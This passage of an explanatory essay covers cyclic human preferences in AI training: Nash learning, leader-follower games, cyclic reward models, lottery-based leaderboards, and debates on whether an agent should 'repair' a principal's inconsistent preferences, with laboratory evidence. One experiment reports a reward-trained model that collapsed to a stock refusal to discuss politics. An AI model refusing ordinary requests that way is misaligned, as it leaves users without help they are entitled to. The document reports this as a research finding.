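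In the 2023 experiments, models learned to summarise text, and a larger language model compared their summaries. It chose the best Nash-trained model's summaries over a reward-trained model's about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this is not a fair comparison, since the two approaches learn from different models of the same data.

### What each method does with the same people

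Suppose 100 annotators hold the flatmates' rankings, with 36 ranking A, B, C, another 32 ranking B, C, A, and the last 32 ranking C, A, B. The majorities still form a cycle. Without a penalty, the methods give these results:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| In proportion to first choices | 36% | 32% | 32% |

If four people move from the A group to the B group, the reward-trained model switches from always giving A to always giving B. The Nash probabilities change by only eight points, to 36%, 36% and 28%.

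A welfare argument also supports Nash learning. Halpern and colleagues consider annotators who choose at random but favour the answers they value more, with η measuring how sharply their choices respond to differences in value. They report that when η is large, in the worst case the best possible policy gives people at least about η times as much value on average as reward training does, but at most about η/2 times as much as a maximal lottery does. No rule that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a lower ratio than the maximal lottery's.

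However, Nash learning doesn't always protect minorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Reward training and Nash learning both give the majority's answer every time, because with only two answers there is no cycle that would make Nash learning's lottery include both.

Kim and colleagues instead try to make each answer's probability match the share of people who like it best. Comparisons don't always determine those shares, but they put upper limits on them. In the example above, at most 36% of people can rank A first, because only 36% prefer A to C. By the same reasoning, at most 32% can rank B first, and at most 32% can rank C first. The limits add up to 100%, so the shares must be 36%, 32% and 32%. In other cases, populations with different first choices can produce identical comparisons,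 so the method has to work with a range of possible shares.

### Experiments since 2025

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. A Leader gives an answer, then a Follower sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer. For the 100 annotators, the Leader gives A, the answer that loses to its strongest rival by the smallest margin, and the Follower replies with C. If asked again, the Follower replies to C with B. The broker led the tenant round the flats in the same order, but here each step is free and the user can stop at any answer.

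If annotators are evenly split, a user who asks three times is certain to see their favourite answer, compared with a 70% chance in three independent draws from the Nash lottery.

To test this, Pásztor and colleagues used 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained one reward model for each quality and combined the five models' votes on every pair of answers. They then trained a small language model (half a billion parameters) in three ways.

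| Trained model | Preferred to the starting model | Same comparison, with each model's best of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 59% | 34% |
| Nash-trained | 73% | 72% |
| Leader, then Follower for further answers | 74% | 77% |

The reward-trained model did worse because it had come to give a single stock answer, an apology for being unable to discuss politics. The Nash-trained model and the Leader tied when compared directly, but the Follower's reply beat the Leader's answer 60.5% of the time.

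This setup favours the game-based methods, because the five-way vote used to train them was also used to judge the results, while the reward-trained model was trained for a high average score. In a larger test, using a model with eight billion parameters, the Follower again did well on a benchmark that imitates human preferences. But it obeyed checkable instructions 62% of the time, compared with 67% for the starting model.

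*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores and adds a separate term for cycles. Each answer gets a score and a vector, a short list of numbers. To predict the choice between two answers, the model takes the difference between their scores and adds a term that combines their vectors and changes sign when the answers swap places. This resembles HodgeRank's split of preferences into a part the scores explain and a circular part.

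An earlier design used only the vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed vector length, some cycles are so complex that this design cannot also represent an answer that beats everything in the cycle. A model with a separate score can represent such an answer by giving it a high score.

They checked this on artificial data in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat all three. Their hybrid learned to pick the best answer faster than the vector-only model and ended up more accurate. They also trained the models on about 80,000 real comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers.

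| Base model | Scores only | Vectors only (best version) | Scores and vectors (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The gain on the larger model is less than one point, and scores alone did better in mathematics (64.5% against 60.1%). A version of the Llama hybrid reached 71.3% without one of the constraints meant to keep the cyclic part purely cyclic, higher than any version with that constraint. Huang and colleagues also found that the vectors had probably absorbed some of the ordinary ranking. The improvement may therefore come from a more flexible model rather than from cycles in people's preferences.

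The hybrid made a bigger difference when used to train a language model by self-play. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the model won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% for one trained with scores alone. But the training started with the scores and brought in the cyclic part gradually. By the third round, the cyclic part had a weight of only 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the scores.

### How much of the data is cyclic?

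Pásztor and colleagues measured cycles in their own preference model. For each prompt, they took 20 answers and recorded which answer in each pair the five-way vote favoured. They found cycles for 57% of prompts, and almost 19 million cycles in total.

A few prompts accounted for most of the cycles. A third of all prompts had between one and nine. If coin tosses had decided every pair, each prompt would have had about 285 cycles of length three, plus many longer ones. So the answers were mostly in a consistent order, with some local cycles. Each of the five reward models ranks answers without cycles, so every cycle came from combining their rankings. The researchers also counted longer and more complex answers as worse, which probably put those two criteria in conflict with helpfulness.

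Pásztor and colleagues also cite two studies that found cycles in language models' judgments. As with people, some of these cycles may come from random mistakes.

Pooling can even create cycles within one model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that some of these cycles arise because a model switches between several consistent rankings from one question to the next, much as the academic adviser's ranking changed from day to day.

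Training data rarely show whether an individual annotator has cyclic preferences, because detecting a cycle takes at least three comparisons by the same person, and the data are sparse. Laboratory studies find few people with stable cycles, so cycles in the data more likely come from pooling comparisons. In that case, no annotator has made a mistake, and a single score hides a disagreement between people or a conflict between qualities.

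### Ranking AI models by lottery

The same problem arises when people compare AI models. The leaderboard LMArena has people choose the better of two models' answers and ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers replacing the ranking with a maximal lottery over models. The models that the lottery could select form a top tier, and exact copies of a model don't distort the result.

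They find that an ordinary maximal lottery is too sensitive to who votes. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree on the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, so their preferences form a cycle. If 51% of the voters are English speakers, the lottery always picks model 1. If 49% are, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each and model 2 only 1% of the time.

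A robust lottery instead maximises the worst result over a range of possible mixes of voters. Khalaf and colleagues divided LMArena's votes into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The robust lottery did better than the ordinary one on new votes from the worst-served group, but slightly worse for the best-served groups.

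The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also means that no other model beat it in the pooled votes, so there was no cycle at the top. But the language groups disagreed. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two voters from different language groups would come from groups with opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. On this leaderboard, differences between groups seem to matter more than cycles.

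### The case for keeping scores

Scoring 100 answers takes 100 readings, while comparing every pair takes 4,950, although vector models like Huang and colleagues' avoid most of the extra computation. A model trained on scores can also give the same answer every time, which is better than choosing by lottery when users need consistency. And when a cycle comes from careless annotators, developers want to remove it.

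Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give a mathematical reason to expect little difference in many cases. In their method, the model takes an answer, draws a replacement, favouring answers that people prefer to it, and then repeats. They prove that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the first round gives nearly the same result as training on average-preference scores. The cyclic part has an effect only from the second round on, and two rounds capture most of that effect. Nash learning behaves in almost the same way. The result doesn't apply to the tenant, whose answers were 86% circular by HodgeRank's measure, but it may well apply to the data behind most reward models.

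Developers who keep using scores can still check what the scores leave out. In the symmetric cycle, the fitted model predicts 50% for pairs that people decide two to one, and developers can easily detect that gap if they collect repeated comparisons of the same three answers. Where the gap is large, they could fit several reward models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for choosing a small set of reward models that together reproduce the observed comparisons. Each model is consistent, and developers can still see where the models disagree.

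## Does repair impose values that the principal never held?

The ranking closest to the tenant's answers, by the Kemeny method, is A, B, C. An agent that adopts this ranking acts as if the tenant prefers A to C. But the tenant has confirmed that they prefer C to A, and would pay up to €100 to have C instead.

While all three flats are free, the reversal does little harm, because any flat the agent rents will go against one of the tenant's answers. It does more harm when B is gone and the agent still picks A over C. If the agent has also kept the tenant's other two amounts, it values A at €500 more than C, so it would pay €499 to move the tenant from C to A, even though the tenant would then pay up to €100 to move back.

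Someone could defend the agent by claiming that the tenant really prefers A to C, even if the stated answers don't show it. Economists have long debated such claims under the name "preference purification."

### The chooser inside the person

Purified preferences are the ones a person would supposedly act on if they reasoned without error. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that people may have no such preferences. One of their main targets is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges", changes in presentation that steer people towards better choices. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, a cafeteria's customers tend to take whichever food is most prominent, and the director has to arrange the counter somehow. Thaler and Sunstein want the director to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by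 themselves".

The argument against purification runs as follows:

1. The director needs preferences that stay the same however the counter looks. If a customer's purified preferences also changed with the display, they couldn't determine which display is best.
2. The preferences have to be the customer's own judgements. If the aim were simply to improve health, the director could consult a dietician and ignore what customers would choose.
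3. Purification therefore assumes that every customer has a capacity to reason their way to one consistent set of judgements, and that poor attention, memory or self-control gets in the way. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent.
4. Psychology gives no reason to believe in it. Psychologists explain the effect of the display by what catches a customer's attention, and the explanation is the same whether the customer takes cake or fruit. Calling one of the choices a mistake explains nothing further.
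5. Even perfect reasoning might not produce a single consistent ordering.

To support the last step, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all the information ever published. This improved Joe knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He still has to decide how to weigh that enjoyment against his health, and nobody has shown that any calculation can settle the question. If reasoning does not settle it, he makes no error by taking whatever is at the front.

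Some economists might identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking rather than fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking evolved later, on top of automatic thinking, and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect deliberate thinking to produce a full set of preferences alone.

They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has made a mistake, because price ranks the options objectively. Most choices have no such ranking. In a 1990 experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap seems unreasonable, but it doesn't show which figure is wrong. The same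 is true of the traveller's €60 and €40.

The tenant's case is different because cycles face an objection that framing effects don't. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a judgement about which option is better, all things considered. He agrees with John Broome that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, so the tenant's three answers cannot all be sound judgements. But Hausman doesn't think sound reasoning must rank every pair of options, so a perfect reasoner in the tenant's position might withdraw one answer, or withdraw all three and leave the flats unranked. Even on Hausman's definition, the agent can conclude only that the tenant has made a mistake somewhere, not that the mistake was preferring C to A.

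### Purification without an inner chooser

Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's purified preferences without assuming an inner chooser. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. That seems enough to show that he would prefer fruit if he were thinking straight.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by adding details to the story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. Hausman has to explain why Joe's view at the mirror is his real one. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is asked.

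Regret would be an even worse guide for the tenant, because it would follow the same cycle as their preferences. In A they might wish for C's extra space, in C for B's shorter commute, and in B for A's lower rent.

Another defence does not assume an inner chooser. It defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the person who is consistent but otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. This requires no theory of how the mind works, since the tenant could become consistent by careful thought, by luck, or because a friend pointed out the conflict. Finding the consistent ordering nearest to the tenant's actual preferences is then a rough way to work out what the imaginary tenant would prefer.

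This makes the claim about A and C easier to defend, because the agent only has to say that a more consistent tenant would prefer A, not that the real tenant does. But it must explain why the real tenant should live in the flat that an imaginary one prefers. The best available answer is that consistent preferences are better evidence of what is good for a person, much as consistent testimony is better evidence of what happened. That evidence is weak here, because keeping the other two answers exactly as they are requires changing the comparison of A and C by €600, so the imaginary tenant is not very similar to the real one.

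There may also be several imaginary tenants who are equally similar to the real one. Without the euro amounts there are three, each with a different favourite flat. The agent could break the tie using general knowledge about what is good for people. If long commutes make most people unhappy, that counts against the ranking with C at the top. This may be sensible, but the tenant didn't supply the tiebreaker. Repairing one set of preferences can also create conflicts elsewhere. If the tenant prefers C to A because they plan to work from home, and the agent reverses that preference, the new preference conflicts with the plan.

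### The case for repair

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, defend repair without claiming to know people's underlying preferences. They distinguish empirical alignment, which fits an AI system to people's observed behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which fits it to principles set in advance. They favour prescriptive alignment because people can usually state sensible rules but often fail to follow them.

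Transitivity is one of the main examples Rodemann and colleagues use. They argue that people accept it as a rule but break it when there are many options and the situation keeps changing. An AI system that copied these choices would reproduce people's limited grasp of the situation instead of helping them get what they want. Rodemann and colleagues would build transitivity in from the start, for instance by having the agent skip any question whose answer the rule already implies.

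A test of two methods for generating text from the same language model supports the general argument. One method's output was statistically closer to human writing, while the other's scored higher on a fixed measure of coherence and variety. When people compared the results, 66% found the second method's text more coherent. So people don't always prefer the system that imitates them most closely. But human judgement decided which text was better in this test, and the tenant has already given the equivalent judgement about A and C.

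The argument is strong when a person has lost track of their answers. Someone who compares 100 flats over several weeks could easily contradict themselves without noticing, and would probably be glad if the agent resolved the contradiction. Most cycles an agent meets are probably of this kind, since the experiments found few people with stable cycles. Rodemann and colleagues say only that violations are "often" due to a lack of overview. The tenant is an exception, having compared just three flats and confirmed every answer.

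People who see their own cycle may react in different ways, and only experiments can establish how common each reaction is. Some will change an answer, leaving the agent nothing to repair. Others accept transitivity and still feel drawn to all three answers. Leonard Savage faced a similar conflict with his axioms for expected utility when the economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Savage chose 1 and 4, a combination his axioms forbid. He then rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

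| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100 because, within each pair, they pay the same whichever gamble he takes. On the other 11 tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2.5 million, and decided he wouldn't. He switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

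Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage doing this for himself, but they doubt that he found the one correct answer. His axioms showed only that his two choices were inconsistent. He would have been just as consistent if he had kept gamble 4 and switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2. An agent that knew his original choices and his axioms could not have worked out which choice he would change.

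Finally, some people will see the conflict between their choices and deny that anything is wrong. Oliver, who studies social policy, argues that people who choose inconsistently may regard neither choice as a mistake, and he calls the habit of assuming otherwise an "error error". The argument for prescriptive alignment doesn't cover these people, because it relies on the person agreeing with the rule and they don't accept it for the choice at hand.

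### More than one acceptable way to weigh things

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that defenders of purified preferences face a dilemma. If these preferences are real states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only what the person would want in other circumstances, they may be a poor guide to what the person wants now. For example, a person might not want to read if they knew everything, but that is no reason to take away their books now.

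Thoma's solution is to start from what a person basically cares about and treat preferences between options as conclusions drawn from it. The tenant cares about low rent, a short commute and space. These desires are real but vague, and there may be several equally acceptable ways to weigh them. An agent that picks one and presents it as the tenant's own is, in her words, "imposing precision where there is none".

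Thoma points out that a rational person might have to pick one weighting arbitrarily and stick to it, perhaps to avoid exploitation. So it may be unreasonable for the tenant to switch between weightings. But if the choice is arbitrary, the agent can't discover which weighting the tenant would have picked.

Thoma uses this account to defend Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule, which leaves buying and declining the cover unranked at prices between €40 and €60. Both of the traveller's prices may reflect acceptable ways of valuing the cover, so it may be indeterminate whether buying is better in that range.

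The rule works less well for the tenant because it reproduces the cycle, and a cycle can't accurately describe what serves the tenant's desires. If every acceptable weighting put A above B and B above C, every one would also put A above C. So on Thoma's view, at least one of the tenant's answers must depend on a weighting that other acceptable weightings contradict. The agent should conclude that no flat is definitely best, even though the tenant's answers sounded definite.

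Thoma also has a doubt about her own approach, which lets an agent overrule people who choose a poor means to their ends while respecting those ends. If we defer to people who may be wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't also defer to them about how to achieve it.

### Stating the values behind a repair

If the evidence doesn't determine a person's true preferences, whoever works them out has to add something. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should say openly what they are adding. They define three values that an economist might hold:

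- **Normative individualism:** one option can be better for a person than another only if the person would choose it over the other in at least one context. If they would choose it in every context, it must be better.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for a person doesn't depend on the context in which they choose.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** whatever a person chooses in a given context is better for them in that context.

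The first value implies the other two when choices are the same in every context. If choices vary with context, context-independence and sovereignty contradict each other, and the economist has to give up at least one.

Under normative individualism, an agent could either buy or decline for the traveller at €50, because the traveller's choice at that price depends on the wording. The tenant, as far as anyone knows, always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, so any ranking of the flats violates normative individualism by reversing at least one of these choices. By this standard, repairing the tenant's cycle is a more serious intervention than settling on one price for the traveller, unless the tenant would choose differently in some other context.

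Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want to keep normative individualism but think that full consumer sovereignty goes too far, because it doesn't account for addiction or manipulation. They propose a weaker value, consumer autonomy, under which we can take a choice as showing what is better for a person only if the person knows about any irrelevant features that influenced it. In their example, a voter's choice fails this condition because the voter cares about a politician's programme but is also unknowingly swayed by how often the politician appears on social media.

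The traveller's agent could meet the condition by explaining that the seller's wording changes the traveller's price by €20. The traveller needs to know this, but knowing it may not be enough, since an addict can know exactly what drives a choice and still wish it didn't. The tenant may only need to hear that they have been deciding each comparison by the widest difference. If they know this and still stand by all three answers, they satisfy the condition, and the agent has one less reason to overrule them.

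This approach still depends on someone deciding which features are irrelevant, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that this is the economist's own judgement. Kolmar (2026) argues in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* that such judgements are unavoidable, because using only a person's behaviour to rank outcomes by how good they are for that person requires a position on what people ought to care about. Even dividing the world into options requires such a judgement.

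If Kolmar is right, an agent that justifies faithful execution as best for the principal isn't neutral either. An agent that treats the seller's two wordings as two different products takes a position on what matters to the traveller. But an agent can also carry out an instruction because the principal gave it, without claiming anything about what is good for them. Repair is harder to justify in that way, unless the principal asked for it.

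### Does the tenant want to be consistent?

The principal might ask for repair. Wanting consistent preferences is itself a preference about other preferences, and people may hold it to different degrees. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as having several layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to general values. The identity layer includes preferences about which motives should guide one's actions. A tenant who likes a clear rule for every decision may want the cycle gone, while another may be content to judge each pair of flats by whatever stands out.

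On this view, an agent should repair only the inconsistencies that the person would like to lose. Someone whose favourite film depends on their mood probably doesn't want a single favourite, though they might want to stop making decisions when they are angry. Treating all such variation as error would leave people with a few crude preferences, but the agent shouldn't protect all of it either, because it would then pursue every passing bias as a goal.

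This gives repair a basis in what the tenant wants, but a general wish to be consistent doesn't determine which of the three answers the agent should drop. The wish may also depend on how the agent asks about it, just as Joe's idea of his true self may depend on where he is standing.

A repair can also change what the person prefers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. If this also happens when an agent chooses for them, a tenant whose agent put them in A may come to prefer it to C. The agent's records would then seem to confirm the repair, although the ranking was wrong when the agent adopted it.

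### Three different complaints

People who object to repair may mean that the new ordering misrepresents the principal's values, that it was chosen arbitrarily from equally good orderings, or that the agent imposed it without consent. A method can face one of these objections but not the others. The table shows how the first two apply to the main methods.

| Method | Is it false of the principal? | Is it arbitrary? |
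|---|---|---|
| Reverse the fewest answers | Yes, it reverses one of the tenant's answers | Yes, three rankings tie |
| Reverse the weakest answers (Kemeny) | Yes, it puts A above C | Only in the choice of measure |
| Fit scores to the amounts (HodgeRank) | Yes, it puts A above C and makes B and C equal | Only in the choice of measure |
| Keep only preferences that pass a strict test (transitive core) | No, but it drops all three answers | Only in the choice of test |
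| Average the traveller's prices | Probably, as the traveller gave neither wording a price of €50 | Yes, it depends on how often the traveller heard each wording |
| Correct for typical biases | Probably, as €27 is below both of the traveller's prices | Partly, as other models of the bias give other prices |
| Discard a price based on a misunderstanding | No, if the traveller really did misunderstand | No |

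An agent can use a repaired ranking without falsely claiming that the principal holds it. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey to go on. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers and use it to decide, without claiming that it describes what the patient wants. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation and compare it to a map of unemployment that gives every jobseeker one home address, although some have two and others have none. The tenant's agent could likewise say that it treated the tenant as ranking the flats A, B, C because it needed some ranking to work with. That would be honest, but the ranking would still be arbitrary, and the agent would still have no reason to use it when only A and C are left.

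Whether a repair is accurate is separate from whether the principal consents to it. A traveller who misunderstood the policy may still object if the agent discards one of their prices without telling them, even if the correction is accurate. A tenant who is tired of looking at flats may say "just pick an order and stick to it", which gives the agent permission to use a ranking that is false and arbitrary. Methods that leave the preferences alone can also lack consent. A tenant might reject a policy of refusing every paid swap, or of drawing lots among the flats, if the agent explained it.

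Faithful execution can also be an imposition if the principal would rather have the agent step in. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. Some citizens who know that their choices vary with context may still want officials to respect those choices, while others may want to be protected from them. An official who follows either policy without asking has made that decision for the citizens.

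## Do people want their inconsistent choices corrected?

Economists have tested this in laboratories. In the most direct experiments, participants either make a choice themselves or let a consistency rule such as transitivity make it for them, and the outcome can affect their pay. A principal faces much the same decision with an AI agent, since participants who use the rule are letting a simple program infer what they want from their other answers.

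### Handing a choice to a rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants saw rules drawn with coloured circles, each circle standing for an unknown gamble with prizes of up to $30. Under the transitivity rule, if a person chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them. They could accept each rule or keep the choice for themselves.
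2. They made 33 choices among gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules with them.
3. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

One randomly drawn decision then determined each person's pay. If that decision was to accept a rule, the person received the payout from a gamble chosen according to that rule.

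Six of the rules were standard choice axioms, the consistency rules that economists expect rational choices to obey. Because some people might accept any rule an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included six control rules, each reversing the conclusion of one axiom. Under the control rule for transitivity, anyone who chose A over B and B over C is assigned C over A, which is the tenant's cycle.

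People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time. They accepted transitivity 83% of the time and its control rule 11% of the time. But they broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and those they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those who accepted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once.

This is what people did when they saw the conflict:

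| Response | All six axioms (468 violations) | Transitivity (41) | Opposite of transitivity (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 12% | 27% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a choice that someone changes at this stage as a mistake by the person's own standards. They are less sure how to interpret the conflicts people left alone. Tiredness may explain some of them. In a second version of the experiment, where keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at their last.

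Accepting transitivity as a rule is a smaller commitment than accepting a repair, so the figures for transitivity support repair less than they seem to. In the first stage, people let the rule supply an answer they had not yet given, whereas an agent that repairs the tenant's preferences overrules an answer the tenant has given and confirmed. Even if the tenant accepted the rule, the agent wouldn't know which of the three answers to overrule.

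In the third stage, people did overrule their own answers, but they chose which ones to change. The 66% includes any change that removed the violation, so it doesn't show whether people gave up their weakest preference, as the Kemeny method would.

### Does the result hold for every rule?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, analysed the same data one axiom at a time. They asked whether people who broke a rule were more likely to change their choices if the rule was an axiom than if it was the opposite of one. This was clearly true of only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, which is Sen's contraction condition, removing an option that someone didn't choose shouldn't change the choice.

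Bayle and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that people see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. This is probably too pessimistic for at least one of them, the consistency axiom, which requires a person who chooses one gamble over another to do so every time. In the original data, people corrected 79% of their violations of this axiom and never dropped it. The comparison with the opposite rule was inconclusive because hardly anyone had accepted that rule, which left only seven violations to compare with.

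Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite. People who accepted the axiom and broke it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the same figures were 71% and 17%. The online difference is in the same direction but much smaller. Since half the participants accepted an absurd rule, many of them may not have been reading closely.

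No one repeated the test for transitivity in this new sample, so the two-thirds figure still rests on 41 violations. Most of them probably had little in common with the tenant's cycle. Bayle and colleagues point out that two of the three transitivity tests contained an option that was clearly better than the rest. Few people broke transitivity there, and those who did were probably not paying attention. The third test was a price list, where people choose between a gamble and a series of rising sums of money. Someone who takes $5 instead of the gamble, but then takes the gamble instead of $6, has broken transitivity, because they surely prefer $6 to $5. Most people would want to fix that mistake as soon as they noticed it, but the tenant's cycle contains no such obvious mistake.

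Some people may also change their choices out of deference. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online experiment with 500 people on independence, the axiom of expected utility that Savage broke when Allais questioned him. When participants' choices violated a rule, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. So when an agent points out an inconsistency, some people may agree only because they trust the agent.

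### An experiment with the opposite result

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and found that most clear violations were intentional. They tested four axioms, left out the control rules, and called each rule a "choice assistant", which they explained with flavours of ice cream. Their main analysis covers 237 people at the University of Bonn.

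Their tests of transitivity came from the 1991 experiment on regret by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. Here is one of the two sets of gambles, with names added:

| Gamble | 32% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | €20 | €6 | €6 | €0 |
| Middle bet | €15 | €15 | €2 | €0 |
| Steady bet | €10 | €10 | €10 | €0 |

A single draw settles all three gambles. Someone who chooses between each pair by the widest gap, as the tenant does, prefers the middle bet to the long shot (a gap of €9), the steady bet to the middle bet (€8), and the long shot to the steady bet (€10). No gamble is obviously best, since the long shot pays only €1.28 more on average than the steady bet.

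In the first stage, 68% of participants accepted transitivity as a rule. In the second, 28% of participants broke it at least once, and those who had accepted it broke it about as often as those who had not. All participants could then revise any of their responses, including those who had not accepted the rule and those who had never broken it.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ends up not accepting the rule and still breaks it. Of the 67 people who broke transitivity, 30 did so intentionally and 11 by mistake. The other 26 fitted neither definition, for example because they accepted the rule throughout but kept breaking it. Across all four axioms, 70% of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional.

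### Why the two experiments disagree about transitivity

Much of the disagreement comes from which participants the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had accepted the rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had accepted transitivity at the start, intentional violations fell from 73% of clear cases to under half, and their number no longer differed significantly from that of mistaken violations.

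Both ways of counting are biased. Leaving out people who declined the rule removes those most likely to keep cyclic choices. But including them can count inaction as a decision. In the Bonn data, someone who broke the rule and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator if they had declined the rule, but as unclear if they had accepted it. Tiredness can therefore add to the intentional cases but not to the mistakes. Across the four axioms, people had changed their minds about the rule in only 29% of the intentional cases. In the rest, they had declined it from the beginning.

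Declining a rule is also weak evidence that a person disagrees with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a person may agree with a rule but expect to follow it without help, and people generally like to make their own choices. A tenant might think preferences should be transitive and still not want software to enforce this.

An agent whose principal has asked for consistent choices should use the results for the people who accepted the rule. Repairing preferences by default would affect everyone, so an agent that plans to do this should use the results for everyone, and the Bonn results count against that plan.

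How the gambles were displayed seems to matter less. Herweg and colleagues had shown participants what they might miss under each outcome, because fear of regret is a possible reason to break an axiom. Critics had complained that the American experiment hid such reasons. But when another 112 people saw only a list of prizes and probabilities for each gamble, even more of them broke transitivity (45%), and 83% of the clear cases were intentional.

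The control rules may have led more people to accept transitivity, since it looks more attractive beside its opposite. That could be why 83% accepted it in Ohio and 68% in Bonn, though the two experiments also differed in language and wording.

The revision stage differed too. In Ohio, participants dealt with each violation separately and read that their choices were inconsistent with the rule. In Bonn, they saw all their choices related to a rule together, and read only what the choice assistant would have chosen. People who see the same pattern twice may conclude there is a reason for it, and people who have to deal with several choices at once may find it easier to change nothing. Herweg and colleagues did not vary the control rules and the revision stage separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

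Differences between the gambles are another likely cause. The American tests mostly caught slips, while the German ones encouraged people to weigh one large difference against several small ones. The German tests are the better guide for someone like the tenant, although they produced only 41 clear cases.

### Arguing with people about their choices

Researchers tried to persuade people to choose consistently long before letting rules choose for them. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews this work. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed decision theory with a group of business executives, spending about half an hour with each. By the end, most of their choices were consistent with its axioms, but later researchers worried that the discussion had pressured them to agree. In Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive choices, the students endorsed transitivity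 when he pointed out their cycles.

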